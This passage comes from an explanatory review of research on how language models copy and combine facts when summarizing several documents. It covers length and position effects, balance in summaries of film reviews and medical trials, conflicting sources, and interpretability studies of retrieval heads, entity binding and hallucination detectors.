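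| Qwen3 235B | 96.2% | 94.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 95.1% | 85.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 82.8% | 43.7% |

Some models are much less accurate when a question requires combining documents than when one document is enough, while the best models are almost equally accurate on both. A model that shows no gap on shorter inputs can still show one on longer inputs. Qwen3 Coder 480B answered about 93% of both single-document and cross-document questions correctly at 32,000 tokens. At 200,000 tokens, it answered 82% of the single-document questions correctly but only 61% of the cross-document ones.

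The answers are short, and the documents were made from templates, where facts are probably easier to find than in ordinary prose. The cross-document questions also required more arithmetic and reasoning, so a model could fail one without attaching a detail to the wrong source. Roig doesn't count such failures as hallucinations.

### Longer inputs, same evidence

Chen and colleagues found little effect of length, but length can cause errors even when the evidence stays the same. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put all the information needed for a problem in one block at the start of the input, the question at the end, and irrelevant text in between. At 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 exam problems word for word, but its accuracy in solving them was 24.2% lower than without the filler.

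Accuracy still dropped when Du and colleagues replaced the filler with blank space. It also dropped when they blocked the model from attending to the filler, so that the only remaining change was the greater distance between the evidence and the question.

The effect was less consistent in stronger models. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 points on math problems but only 1 point on exam questions, and Gemini gained 6 points on the math problems. The two studies also tested different changes in length. Du and colleagues compared a short prompt with one many times longer, while Chen and colleagues roughly doubled the length of prompts that already contained many items.

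Recent models still make more mistakes on longer documents, even when they work on only one and the mistakes can't come from merging. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) had GPT 5.4 edit documents repeatedly and found that it damaged them more as their size grew from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens. The gap between short and long documents widened over 20 rounds of editing.

### Where a document stands in the input

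Adding documents also moves some of them into the middle of the input, where models often use information less well. Wan and colleagues tested whether summaries are less faithful to documents in the middle. They matched each summary sentence to the document that supported it best and compared the scores by position. On four of six datasets, summaries were generally more faithful to the first and last documents than to those in between.

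That comparison can't rule out that the middle documents were simply harder to summarize, so Wan and colleagues changed the order in a second test. They ranked the documents' importance by their similarity to a reference summary and put the most important ones at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. The table gives the faithfulness scores of GPT-4o's summaries.

| Dataset | Important documents first | In the middle | Last |
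|---|---|---|---|
| MultiXScience (short scientific texts) | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| MultiNews (news articles) | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| SummHay (100 documents per set) | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |
| ArXiv (sections of one paper) | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| PubMed (sections of one paper) | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |

The middle was the worst position for faithfulness on MultiXScience and, by a small margin, on MultiNews, but it was slightly the best for sections of a paper. On SummHay, with about 88,000 words of input, the end was far better than the beginning or middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that models focus more on the end when the input is very long. Position clearly affects faithfulness, but only some of these results fit the "lost in the middle" pattern.

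The position of sources can affect automatic checkers too. When GPT-4o checked summaries of news articles against all the articles at once, changing the order of the articles changed its balanced accuracy by up to 7.8 points. Checking against one article at a time avoids this.

Models released since then still have trouble with material in the middle of the input. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested nine models on math problems placed at different points in the input. Kimi k2.5 solved 40% of the problems in the middle of an 8,000-token input, and 92% when each problem appeared there twice. Adding a copy at the end brought all nine models within 4 points of their accuracy on problems placed only at the end. *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, also found the lowest accuracy for answers in the middle on tasks involving words or paragraphs. But when the task was to fill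 in a missing sentence, most models did best in the middle, apparently by relying on superficial clues.

These tests don't measure the faithfulness of summaries, and position may matter less in ordinary use. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites Cuconasu and colleagues, who found in 2025 that position had only a marginal effect in practical retrieval systems, where it affects distracting passages as well as useful ones.

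### Where a sentence stands in the output

Models also make more errors late in a long answer. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, had four models summarize single documents of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The summaries were up to 30% as long as the source. A program split each summary into small claims, scored whether the document entailed each one, and averaged the scores for each fifth of the summary.

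For documents of 8,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 0.76 in the first fifth of its summaries to 0.61 in the last. Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini also got worse toward the end, while Mistral 7B mostly did not. Scores for human-written summaries dipped in the middle and then recovered, so the decline isn't inherent to summaries. The decline coincided with a shift of attention from the source to the model's own text.

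Every summary had only one source, so merging documents can't explain the pattern. A set of ten documents usually needs a longer summary than a set of two, so some of the errors in the longer summary could come from its length. This effect may be modest, because Llama's average score over the whole summary was 0.72 for 1,000-token documents and 0.70 for 8,000-token documents, even though the summaries of the longer documents were much longer.

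Belem and colleagues found the same tendency in summaries of several documents. Later bullets were less likely to match a reference insight, whether the summary covered two documents or ten. The first few bullets were an exception, because summaries often opened with a general remark that matched no reference insight. Keeping only the first five bullets of GPT-4o's summaries of two news articles lowered the false discovery rate by 6.1 points but also lowered recall by 4.7.

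## Tests of whether a summary reflects the balance of its sources

Most experiments on the number of sources score statements one at a time. A summary can pass such a check and still be unrepresentative, like this one of the painkiller trials: "In 80 children, pain did not change, and in 400 adults, pain fell by 10%. In 200 adults, however, pain fell by 30%." It reports every trial's result accurately, but the "however" makes the 30% result sound decisive, although it comes from the smaller adult trial.

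DeYoung and colleagues judge balance by the weighted mean of the sources' results. Weighted by number of patients, the mean for these trials is a 14.7% fall in pain, about half the figure the summary emphasizes.

Weighting trials by their number of patients is a simplification. Researchers doing a meta-analysis often weight each trial's result by the inverse of its variance, so that more precise results count for more. The two methods give the same average if patients' results are equally spread out in every trial. If the results in trial A had twice the standard deviation of those in the other trials, its weight would fall to a quarter, from 200 to 50, and the average would be (50 × 30 + 80 × 0 + 400 × 10) / 530, or 10.4%.

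Pooling results can support a conclusion that no single source reached. Suppose two trials each find that pain fell by 10 points, with a standard error of 6 points. Neither result is statistically significant, because 10/6 is about 1.7 and the usual threshold is 1.96. Pooled, the trials give the same fall with a standard error of 6/√2, or about 4.2 points. That result is significant, because 10/4.2 is about 2.4. A model that copied either trial's conclusion would miss the significant overall result.

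### Film reviews and medical trials

DeYoung and colleagues first tested balance on film reviews. For each film, the website Rotten Tomatoes publishes a short summary of the critics' opinions and a score, which is the percentage of reviews that were positive. The researchers had 15 systems summarize the reviews and used a small language model to rate how positive each summary was. They then calculated R², the proportion of the variation in the films' scores that these ratings account for. An R² of 1 would mean that the ratings predicted the scores perfectly.

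In a second test, they took films with mixed reviews and removed 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the positive ones, then did the same with the negative ones. The tone of a good summary should change in step with the reviews that remain.

| System | R², original reviews | R², changed mix of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.808 | 0.457 |
| Human-written summaries | 0.697 | not tested |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.611 | 0.551 |
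| PRIMERA | 0.608 | 0.572 |
| QT, which copies sentences from the reviews | 0.592 | 0.634 |
| AceSum | 0.158 | 0.177 |

On the original reviews, GPT-4 scored higher than the human writers, and the other 14 systems scored lower. The human score is not an upper limit, because the program that rated the summaries makes mistakes and the human summaries contained little text for it to rate, averaging 31 tokens compared with 133 for GPT-4's.

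When the mix of reviews changed, most systems' summaries changed too little. They tended to be either clearly positive or clearly negative, and it took a large change in the reviews to switch them. GPT-4 did worse than several smaller models, and QT, the extractive system, did best. DeYoung and colleagues suggest that models may have memorized the website's own summaries in training, or that removing strongly worded reviews made the task harder. If memorization is the reason, GPT-4's score of 0.808 partly reflects what it had learned about the films in training.

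DeYoung and colleagues also shuffled each film's reviews up to 100 times and found that the tone of the summaries varied noticeably with the order, even though the order doesn't change what critics think of the film. QT was unaffected because its method ignores order.

Their other test used about 2,600 systematic reviews from Cochrane, a non-profit that gathers and assesses the trials on medical questions. A program judged whether each summary reported a significant effect, and DeYoung and colleagues compared its judgment with the Cochrane review's own statistics. GPT-4 scored higher than the human authors on F1 (0.628 against 0.577) but lower on accuracy (64.0% against 68.6%). The test is too crude to show which did better, because only about 31% of the reviews had found a significant effect, so a program that always answered "no effect" would also have been right about 69% of the time.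 When DeYoung and colleagues removed trials so that the pooled result should flip, GPT-4's accuracy was 53%.

### Agreement with expert reviewers

Medical experts can judge such summaries in finer detail. Shaib, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Summarizing, Simplifying, and Synthesizing Medical Evidence Using GPT-3 (with Varying Success)*, recruited three people with medical training to read GPT-3's conclusions about the trials behind 50 Cochrane reviews. Many sets of trials were too long for the model, so GPT-3 first summarized each trial's abstract, then wrote a conclusion from those summaries.

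The experts found that the trial summaries supported most of GPT-3's conclusions, but more than half of its conclusions disagreed with those of the Cochrane authors. In most cases, GPT-3 reported that the treatment helped, while the Cochrane authors seem to have been more cautious.

Copying may explain how a conclusion can have support in a source and still be wrong. Over 70% of GPT-3's summaries in the study, including those of single trials, took at least a quarter of their sentences almost unchanged from the input. If GPT-3 copies a sentence from a trial that found a benefit, that trial supports the sentence even if the other trials don't. Some of the disagreement probably has a different cause, because GPT-3 worked from condensed abstracts, while Cochrane authors also assess the quality of the studies.

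*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which 24 models were given the studies that Cochrane reviewers had relied on, in full where the papers were freely available and otherwise as abstracts. The 284 questions asked whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another, and models could also answer that the effect was uncertain or that there was too little data. DeepSeek V3 did best, with 62.4% of its answers correct, and GPT-4.1 got 60.4%. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, did worse than V3.

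The models did best when the correct answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when the effect was uncertain. In the uncertain cases, they usually chose a more definite answer.

Polzak and colleagues also had DeepSeek V3 answer each question from one study at a time. When every study alone led it to the correct answer, it was right 92% of the time with all the studies together. When none of them did, it could not succeed by repeating its conclusion from a single study, and it was right only 41% of the time. Some of those correct answers may be lucky guesses among the five options, but others suggest that DeepSeek V3 can sometimes combine studies to reach a conclusion that it doesn't reach from any one of them. Prompting models to consider each study's design, patients and strength of evidence did not solve the problem.

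A written conclusion gives a model more room for nuance than a choice of five answers. *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) tests models on writing conclusions from the abstracts of the studies behind 81 meta-analyses. Three language models, one of which was also being tested, scored each conclusion against the published one on a scale from 0 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest. It got 3.16 when it was given exactly the right abstracts and 3.17 when it had to search for them among 25,000, so finding the studies was not its main difficulty.

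Gemini scored 2.90 when it had only the title of the meta-analysis, so the abstracts added only about a quarter of a point. Much of its apparent skill at synthesis may have been medical knowledge from its training. The abstracts helped Gemma 27B, a smaller model, more, raising its score from 1.77 to 2.58.

Ha and colleagues then reversed the findings in all the abstracts. Every model's score fell to about 1, because the models based their conclusions on the false findings. Ha and colleagues call this a critical vulnerability, which it is in medicine. But a conclusion that matches false abstracts is faithful to them, so this test measures factuality rather than faithfulness.

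### Copying an expert conclusion or producing one

Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, came close to comparing extraction and synthesis directly. They asked AI agents questions from 268 Cochrane reviews published after the models' training data ended. The agents could search the web, but in one version of the test a filter hid the Cochrane review, so the agents had to work from other sources.

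Jung and colleagues had a language model split each answer into small facts, check them against the review, and check how much of the review's conclusion the answer covered. They combined the two results into an F1 score between 0 and 1. OpenAI's o3-deep-research scored 0.508 when it could find the review and 0.337 when a filter blocked the review. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411 with the filter on. The review's own conclusion scored 0.95.

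All the agents did worse with the filter on, so at least part of their success without it came from finding a synthesis that experts had already written. The filter may exaggerate the difference somewhat, because it also sometimes removed legitimate sources.

Depending on the system, between 45% and 84% of the answers contained at least one fact that contradicted the review. These rates may be too high, because an answer with many facts gives the checker many chances to make a mistake. If the checker wrongly marked 2% of facts as contradictions, an answer with 20 facts and no real contradictions would still have a 33% chance of being counted as contradicting the review.

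The agents' logs are better evidence of what went wrong. Jung and colleagues read 20 of them and found synthesis failures in 18, such as presenting "very uncertain" evidence as more certain than it was, or giving an effect size that was in none of the sources. Only six logs had errors in finding or choosing sources.

Products already in use have the same weakness. Without any filter, 56% of answers from Google AI Overview contradicted the Cochrane review on at least one point, as did 51% of answers from OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians.

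### Missing conclusions and excessive generalizations

People who summarize several documents often write things that none of the documents states outright. Zeweniuk and colleagues found that generalizations and conclusions made up 25% to 30% of the content of human summaries in three collections of news articles and business reviews. The share rises to as much as 35% without the content that their annotator could not match to a source. They then measured how much of each kind of content also appeared in models' summaries of the same documents.

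| Model | Paraphrases matched | Generalizations matched | Conclusions matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 55.6% | 35.5% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 54.0% | 34.1% | 30.9% |
| PRIMERA | 35.1% | 16.7% | 0.0% |

All three models were much better at including points that people had paraphrased than points they had inferred. But a model that misses a point hasn't necessarily made a mistake. One human summary called a theater's quality superb, and a model's statement that the quality justified the cost did not count as a match. Two people might also draw different conclusions from the same documents, and Zeweniuk and colleagues don't report how often a second human summary would match the first.

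When models generalize about scientific research, their conclusions are often too broad. Peters and Chin-Yee had models summarize 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which contained a broad conclusion, such as describing a result as if it applied to patients in general. The table gives the number of summaries that contained a broad conclusion.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request that also warned against inaccuracies |
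|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

The warning helped only with Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have made the other models more likely to produce them, but they haven't tested this explanation. Using the least random output setting lowered the odds of a broad conclusion by 76% compared with a typical setting.

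Peters and Chin-Yee compared language models' summaries of 100 full medical articles with those written by professional experts for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds that a summary contained a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high for the models as for the experts.

*Generics in science communication* (2026) points to a possible cause. It found that language models rated scientific conclusions and generics (unquantified statements such as "the drug relieves pain") more highly than laypeople or experts did. ChatGPT-5 also preferred generics for reporting science, while the human respondents clearly disliked them.

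Peters and Chin-Yee tested only summaries of single texts, but leaving out details about patients could do more harm in a synthesis. If trial A finds that a drug relieves pain in adults and trial B finds that it does not relieve pain in children, the results are compatible. Without the patients' ages, they appear to contradict each other, and a model that has only the shortened findings has no way to determine why.

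### Sources that disagree

Some sources really do contradict each other, and a common way of checking summaries hides this. A checker that accepts a claim if any document supports it will accept "The drug relieves pain" because of trial A, whatever trial B found. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, instead compare every claim with every document. Let *D*⁺ be the number of documents that support a claim, at least in part, and *D*⁻ the number that contradict it. A claim is in conflict if both numbers are above zero. Their first score is the share of claims in conflict, and the second is the average over all claims of

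*D*⁻ / (*D*⁺ + *D*⁻)

Trials A and C support "The drug relieves pain" and trial B contradicts it, so the claim is in conflict and its ratio is 1/3. All three trials at least partly support "The drug relieved pain in adults but not in children" and none contradicts it, so its ratio is 0. Lower scores are better.

Liu and colleagues gave three models web pages that disagreed about contested questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design, and asked for a three-paragraph report. About half of the claims in the reports were in conflict: 51% for GPT-5.4 Mini, 53% for GPT-5.4 Nano and 54% for Qwen3-32B. When the prompt asked the models to hedge and acknowledge disagreement, these figures fell by less than two percentage points. More detailed instructions did no better, and Qwen3's figure rose to 56%.

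Some of these claims may come from balanced reports. Suppose a report says some designers like infinite scrolling because it keeps readers engaged, while others find it makes pages hard to navigate. If the method splits this sentence into two claims, each may contradict the pages on the other side, and the report scores as badly as one that took a side. Liu and colleagues suspect this is why detailed instructions to attribute each view to its source did not lower the scores further.

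### Deciding on the balance before writing

Separating writing from weighing evidence may help if models do the first well and the second poorly. DeYoung and colleagues had 13 of their 15 systems write five varied summaries of each set of sources. They used another program to estimate the balance of the sources and kept the summary closest to that estimate. For the comedy *You Don't Mess with the Zohan*, which 37% of critics liked, the five summaries scored between 0.24 and 0.43 for positive tone, and they kept one that scored 0.41.

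On film reviews, this raised R² from 0.611 to 0.769 for Flan-T5-XL and from 0.608 to 0.749 for PRIMERA. GPT-4's R² barely changed, from 0.808 to 0.814. The smaller models could evidently write summaries with the right balance but did not reliably do so on the first try.

The method worked less well on medical trials, where it kept a summary only if the summary's verdict matched that of most of the trials, and otherwise gave no answer. GPT-4 gave no answer for 45% of the reviews, and its F1 score on the rest rose only from 0.628 to 0.653. Even when DeYoung and colleagues used the correct verdict to choose among GPT-4's five summaries, in 41% of cases none of them matched it. A majority vote is also a poor target, because it ignores the size of the trials and can miss an effect that becomes significant only when researchers pool the results.

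Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, note that language models tend to smooth over disagreement and give too much space to the majority view. In their system, a program represents each document as a set of beliefs and merges the sets by rules that keep track of conflicts. The language model only puts the result into words. This approach gave good results across all the models tested. Some large models did as well without the separate step, handling the disagreement while writing, but others did not.

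A simpler fix is to tell a model where its sources conflict and let it try again. Liu and colleagues tested this on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, after giving the models ten web pages per question. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and from 84.2% to 85.2% for GPT-4.1 mini. A general instruction to pay attention to the evidence raised accuracy less, to 86.8% and 84.5% respectively.

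The feedback sometimes led a model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. One model was asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore and first answered correctly that only importing and selling it are illegal. When it looked again, it changed its answer because several authoritative-looking pages said chewing it was illegal too.

*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2026) describes a system that tries to remove unreliable sources. It splits a draft summary into claims, works out each source's position on each claim, and scores the sources by how informative their agreement with one another is. It then drops the sources that seem unreliable and rewrites the summary, which made the summaries more accurate in the paper's experiments. Agreement could be misleading for the painkiller, however. Trial B differs from the other trials because only it tested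 children, and a system that dropped it would lose the result that matters most to a parent.

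## What happens inside the model when it copies and when it combines

To copy a phrase, a model has to find the right place in its input and repeat what is there. To combine findings, it also has to keep track of which detail belongs to which source. In both cases, what it learned in training can lead it to a different answer. Researchers have studied each of these steps inside language models, mostly with short artificial tasks. None of the studies below was designed to test writing that merges several documents.

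Some studies only observe a model and find a correlation, for example that part of the network behaves differently when the model makes mistakes. Others intervene by changing or switching off that part to see whether the output changes. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) treats attention patterns as a source of hypotheses that must be tested by intervention to establish causes.

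### Finding a match and repeating the next word

A transformer represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates it layer by layer. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. Each head gives every token so far a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and the tokens with the largest weights contribute most to its output. A feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. Feed-forward networks seem to hold much of what the model learned in training.

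The best-known copying mechanism is the induction head. If a text contains "John Smith" and later "John" again, this head gives most weight to the earlier "Smith" and makes the model more likely to write "Smith" next. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) explains that the mechanism requires two heads. One records which token came before each token, and the induction head uses these records to find the token that followed the earlier "John".

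Copying by matching is less reliable when the matched words occur more than once. In the painkiller reports, "pain fell by" is followed by 30% in trial A and 10% in trial C. A model that has written "In 400 adults, pain fell by" and matches only the last three words could continue with either number. To choose the right one, the model has to connect the number with the 400 adults at the start of the sentence.

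### Switching off the heads that copy

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, searched for the heads that copy from long inputs. They hid a sentence, the "needle", in 1,000 to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked a question that it answered. One needle recommended a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco. A head counted as copying a token if it gave that token in the needle its largest weight just as the model wrote the same token. If *k* is the set of tokens in the needle and *g*ₕ the set of tokens that head *h* copied, then

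retrieval score of *h* = |*g*ₕ ∩ *k*| / |*k*|

A head that copied nine tokens of a ten-token needle would score 0.9. Wu and colleagues call heads that averaged more than 0.1 retrieval heads. Only about 3% to 6% of heads met that threshold in models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen 1.5 families.

Switching off the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of all heads, lowered every model's score on the needle test to below 50 out of 100. Switching off the same number of random heads did much less damage. With only the strongest retrieval heads off, the answers lost details, such as the park but not the sandwich. With more off, the models made up fluent answers, such as a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge.

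Models sometimes failed even with all their heads working. In some of these cases, the retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong passage. In others, they gave most of their weight to the first token of the input, which carries little information.

Retrieval heads also matter for more realistic tasks. Switching them off lowered Mistral 7B's score on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1%. The task closest to synthesis was MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia passages. Switching off the heads hurt the model's performance on MuSiQue when it wrote out its reasoning, but had little effect when it gave only an answer. Wu and colleagues suggest that when it gave only an answer, the model relied mainly on what it had learned in training.

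Later interventions had similar results. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) tested a model that reads long documents as images. Switching off its retrieval heads lowered its score on questions about the documents from 48.2% to 5.7%, while switching off the same number of random heads lowered it to 32.2%. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) used tasks closer to aggregation, including counting the items in a category. Switching off the heads that help Qwen and Gemma models find the next item hurt their ability to name it more than switching off other heads in the same layers did.

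These experiments are good evidence that models need a small set of heads to copy from their input. They are weaker evidence about how models reword and merge text. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the retrieval score counts only exact copies, so it may miss heads that find relevant passages by meaning.

### Matching each detail to its owner

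Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied how a model remembers which detail belongs to whom. In one of their short texts, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They proposed that the model attaches matching tags, called binding IDs, to each name and its country. If *e* is the name, *a* the country and *k* the number of the pair, then

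vector for the name = *f*ᴇ(*e*) + *b*ᴇ(*k*)

vector for the country = *f*ᴀ(*a*) + *b*ᴀ(*k*)

The *f* terms represent the words and the *b* terms are the tags. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country whose tag matches Bob's.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this by changing the vectors inside LLaMA 30B. When they swapped the tags on the two countries, accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model now paired Alice with Thailand and Bob with France. When they also swapped the tags on the names, the two changes canceled out and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Adding random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

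They also varied how similar the tags were, this time in LLaMA 13B. When the two tags were nearly the same, accuracy was close to 50%, no better than guessing. The model still had both names and both countries but could no longer match each name to its country.

If a model mixed up the tags for trials A and C, we would expect errors like "In 400 adults, pain fell by 30%." The evidence for this explanation comes from interventions, but only in texts with two or three pairs and questions with one-word answers. Feng and Steinhardt didn't examine how models wrongly combine facts when they summarize.

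### When similar entities multiply

The mechanism becomes less precise as the number of pairs grows. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models (2 to 72 billion parameters) on texts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and asked who loves pie. A model could find Ann in three ways: by her position in the second clause, by the word "pie" paired with her name, or by a pointer directly to "Ann".

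Normally, all three routes lead to the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied internal vectors from a rearranged version of the text, so that each route led to a different name. In a list of 20 groups, position controlled the answer near the beginning and end. In the middle, it explained only about 20% of Gemma 2 2B's answers, and many of the others came from groups close to the one indicated by position.

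They then built a simple formula to predict the model's choices. The score of group *i* is

*w*ₚ × *N*(*i*; *p*, σ²) + *w*ₗ × [*i* = *l*] + *w*ᵣ × [*i* = *r*]

Here *p*, *l* and *r* are the groups that position, the paired word and the pointer indicate, the *w* terms are weights, and a square bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if not. *N* is a bell curve centered on *p*. Its width σ is greatest toward the middle of the list, so position also favors neighboring groups there. On a scale from 0 to 1, the formula's predictions scored 0.95 for similarity to the model's probabilities, while predictions from position alone scored 0.44.

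By this account, a model summarizing 20 similar trials would be most likely to confuse a trial in the middle with one of its neighbors. But researchers were interfering with the model when it made such mistakes in the experiment, so the experiment doesn't show how often the model makes them on its own.

Accuracy without interference varies widely between models. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave 16 open models eight pairs of nouns and actions, then some random tokens, and asked which action went with one of the nouns. Guessing among the eight actions would be right 12.5% of the time. Pythia 410M was right 11% of the time, Qwen2.5 7B 57% and Qwen2.5 14B 98%. This comparison used only lists of eight, so it doesn't show how much accuracy falls with each additional pair.

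When a model gave a wrong answer, the right pairing was often still present in its vectors. Ravulapalli and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the pairing from those vectors, and on questions the models got wrong, it was right about 32% of the time on average. Shifting the vectors toward the classifier's answer raised accuracy in all eight models tested, by an average of 16.8 percentage points. Some binding errors therefore occur because a model fails to use information it has. The classifier did little better than chance when a later instruction had replaced an earlier pairing. News articles with an updated death toll pose a similar problem.

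### Two facts in one sentence

The wording of a text also affects how well a model can tell which things in it are paired. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) tested sentences like "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Here the model has to connect "food" with both Alice preparing and Bob consuming.

Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance at completing statements about these sentences, and larger models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B were often wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro did best and were mostly right. Most models were almost perfect when each fact had its own sentence, as in "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food."

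The painkiller reports are in the easier form, with one result per sentence. The summary "Pain fell by 30% in 200 and by 10% in 400 adults" combines them in one sentence. Another model that checks or builds on this summary may have more trouble interpreting the merged sentence than the originals. Bogdan and Lindsey didn't test this, and they had the models answer without reasoning first. A reasoning model can often avoid the problem by restating the facts in separate sentences.

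Their interventions on Qwen3-32B also suggest that models handle comparison and lookup differently. While reading about Bob, the model kept a second copy of the traits of Alice, the person described just before him. Changing this copy affected whether the model reported a conflict between the two people, but had almost no effect when the model had to name the person with a given trait. For that task, it went back to the words about Alice. The traits of people described earlier, except the first person, were harder to read from the model's vectors.

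Artificial texts make such precise interventions possible, but models may process ordinary prose differently. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026), which studied how models track objects swapped between labeled boxes, acknowledges that its task may not capture all the mechanisms models use in natural text.

### Competition from trained knowledge

A model can also misreport its sources because its training favors a different answer. If many texts in its training data called the painkiller effective, it might write "Trials show the drug works" regardless of what the three reports found.

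Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, tried to measure this competition in Llama chat models that answered questions, summarized news and wrote text from data. They calculated two scores:

- The context score compares the vector of each token the model writes with those of the source tokens that a head gives most weight to. A high score means that the model is writing something close in meaning to what the head is focused on.
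- The knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward network changes the model's predictions for the next token. Sun and colleagues take a large change as a sign that the model is drawing on its training.

In Llama 2 7B, 1,006 of 1,024 attention heads had higher context scores on faithful answers than on hallucinated ones. Knowledge scores in the later layers were higher on hallucinated answers. The model seemed to attend to the relevant passage and then lose the information during generation more often than it failed to attend to the passage.

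Sun and colleagues combined the two scores into a hallucination detector and measured it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random hallucinated answer as more suspicious than a random faithful one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. On RAGTruth, a dataset with human labels, the best version scored 0.75 for Llama 2 7B, 0.82 for Llama 2 13B and 0.75 for Llama 3 8B, which was 0.02 to 0.04 higher than the best alternative for each model.

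These are correlations, but Sun and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they added noise to the heads that copy and amplified the later feed-forward networks. Both changes affected the model's ability to predict faithful answers more than the same changes elsewhere in the network. This shows that these parts matter for faithful writing, but not that they cause most hallucinations in normal use. *LUMINA* (2025) objects that nobody validated whether the two scores measure the use of context and of trained knowledge. *InterpDetect* (2025), which builds on the same method, notes that models sometimes rely too heavily on the supplied text, even when their own knowledge would usefully add to it.

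Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, used a simpler measure, the balance of attention between the source and the model's own output. For each head, let *A*(source) be the average weight on a source token and *A*(new) the average weight on a token the model has already written. Then

lookback ratio = *A*(source) / (*A*(source) + *A*(new))

A classifier was trained on the ratios of all the heads in Llama 2 7B, using either news summaries or answers to questions that GPT-4o had labeled. When the passages to classify were already marked out, its AUC was about 0.9 on the task it was trained on and 0.82 to 0.85 on the other. In a more realistic test, it had to judge every stretch of eight tokens, some of which mixed correct and incorrect content. Its AUC was then 0.85 to 0.87 on the task it was trained on but only 0.66 on the other.

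The evidence linking low attention to the source with hallucination is correlational. Chuang and colleagues also used the classifier to choose among possible continuations, which raised the share of correct XSum summaries from 49.0% to 58.6%. This shows the classifier is useful, but choosing among continuations doesn't test whether changing the attention itself would prevent errors.

The ratio also depends on length, which is a problem when there are several documents. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to a 1,000-token source and 10% to 50 new tokens. The averages per token are 0.0009 and 0.002, so the ratio is about 0.31. If the same 90% is spread over three such sources, the ratio falls to about 0.13, although the source material gets just as much attention overall. A classifier trained on single articles could wrongly treat this drop as a warning sign.

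Both methods could also miss binding errors. When a model writes "30%" after "In 400 adults", it may be attending mainly to trial A. The lookback ratio would then be high because trial A is a source, and the context score would be high because "30%" matches the text the model is attending to. Competition from trained knowledge therefore explains an invented claim like "Side effects were rare" better than it explains the false fusion.

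### How errors could add up

Merging might produce more errors simply because a merged statement depends on more details. "The larger of the two adult trials had the smaller effect" depends on four: the sizes of trials A and C and their results. If a model gets each detail right 98% of the time, its mistakes are independent, and any mistake makes the statement false, then the chance of error with *n* details is

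1 − 0.98ⁿ

The chance that a statement contains an error is 2% if it has one detail and 7.8% if it has four.

This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and the assumption of independence is doubtful because the same heads help with many different lookups. Wu and colleagues found 12 heads in Llama 2 7B that were active whatever the needle was, so disrupting them could affect several details at once. Binding errors can also come in pairs, since a model that swaps the results of two trials gets both wrong.

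When errors cluster, fewer statements contain an error. If the average error rate is 2% per detail, the rate for statements with four details can range from 2%, if all four details are always wrong together, to 8%, if no two are ever wrong in the same statement. Independent errors give a rate close to the maximum. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on 95% of statements but gets each detail wrong 40% of the time on the other 5%. The average is still 2% per detail, but only 4.4% of statements contain an error.

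Some mistakes also cancel out. If a model swaps both the sizes and the results of the two adult trials, its statement that the larger trial had the smaller effect will still be correct.

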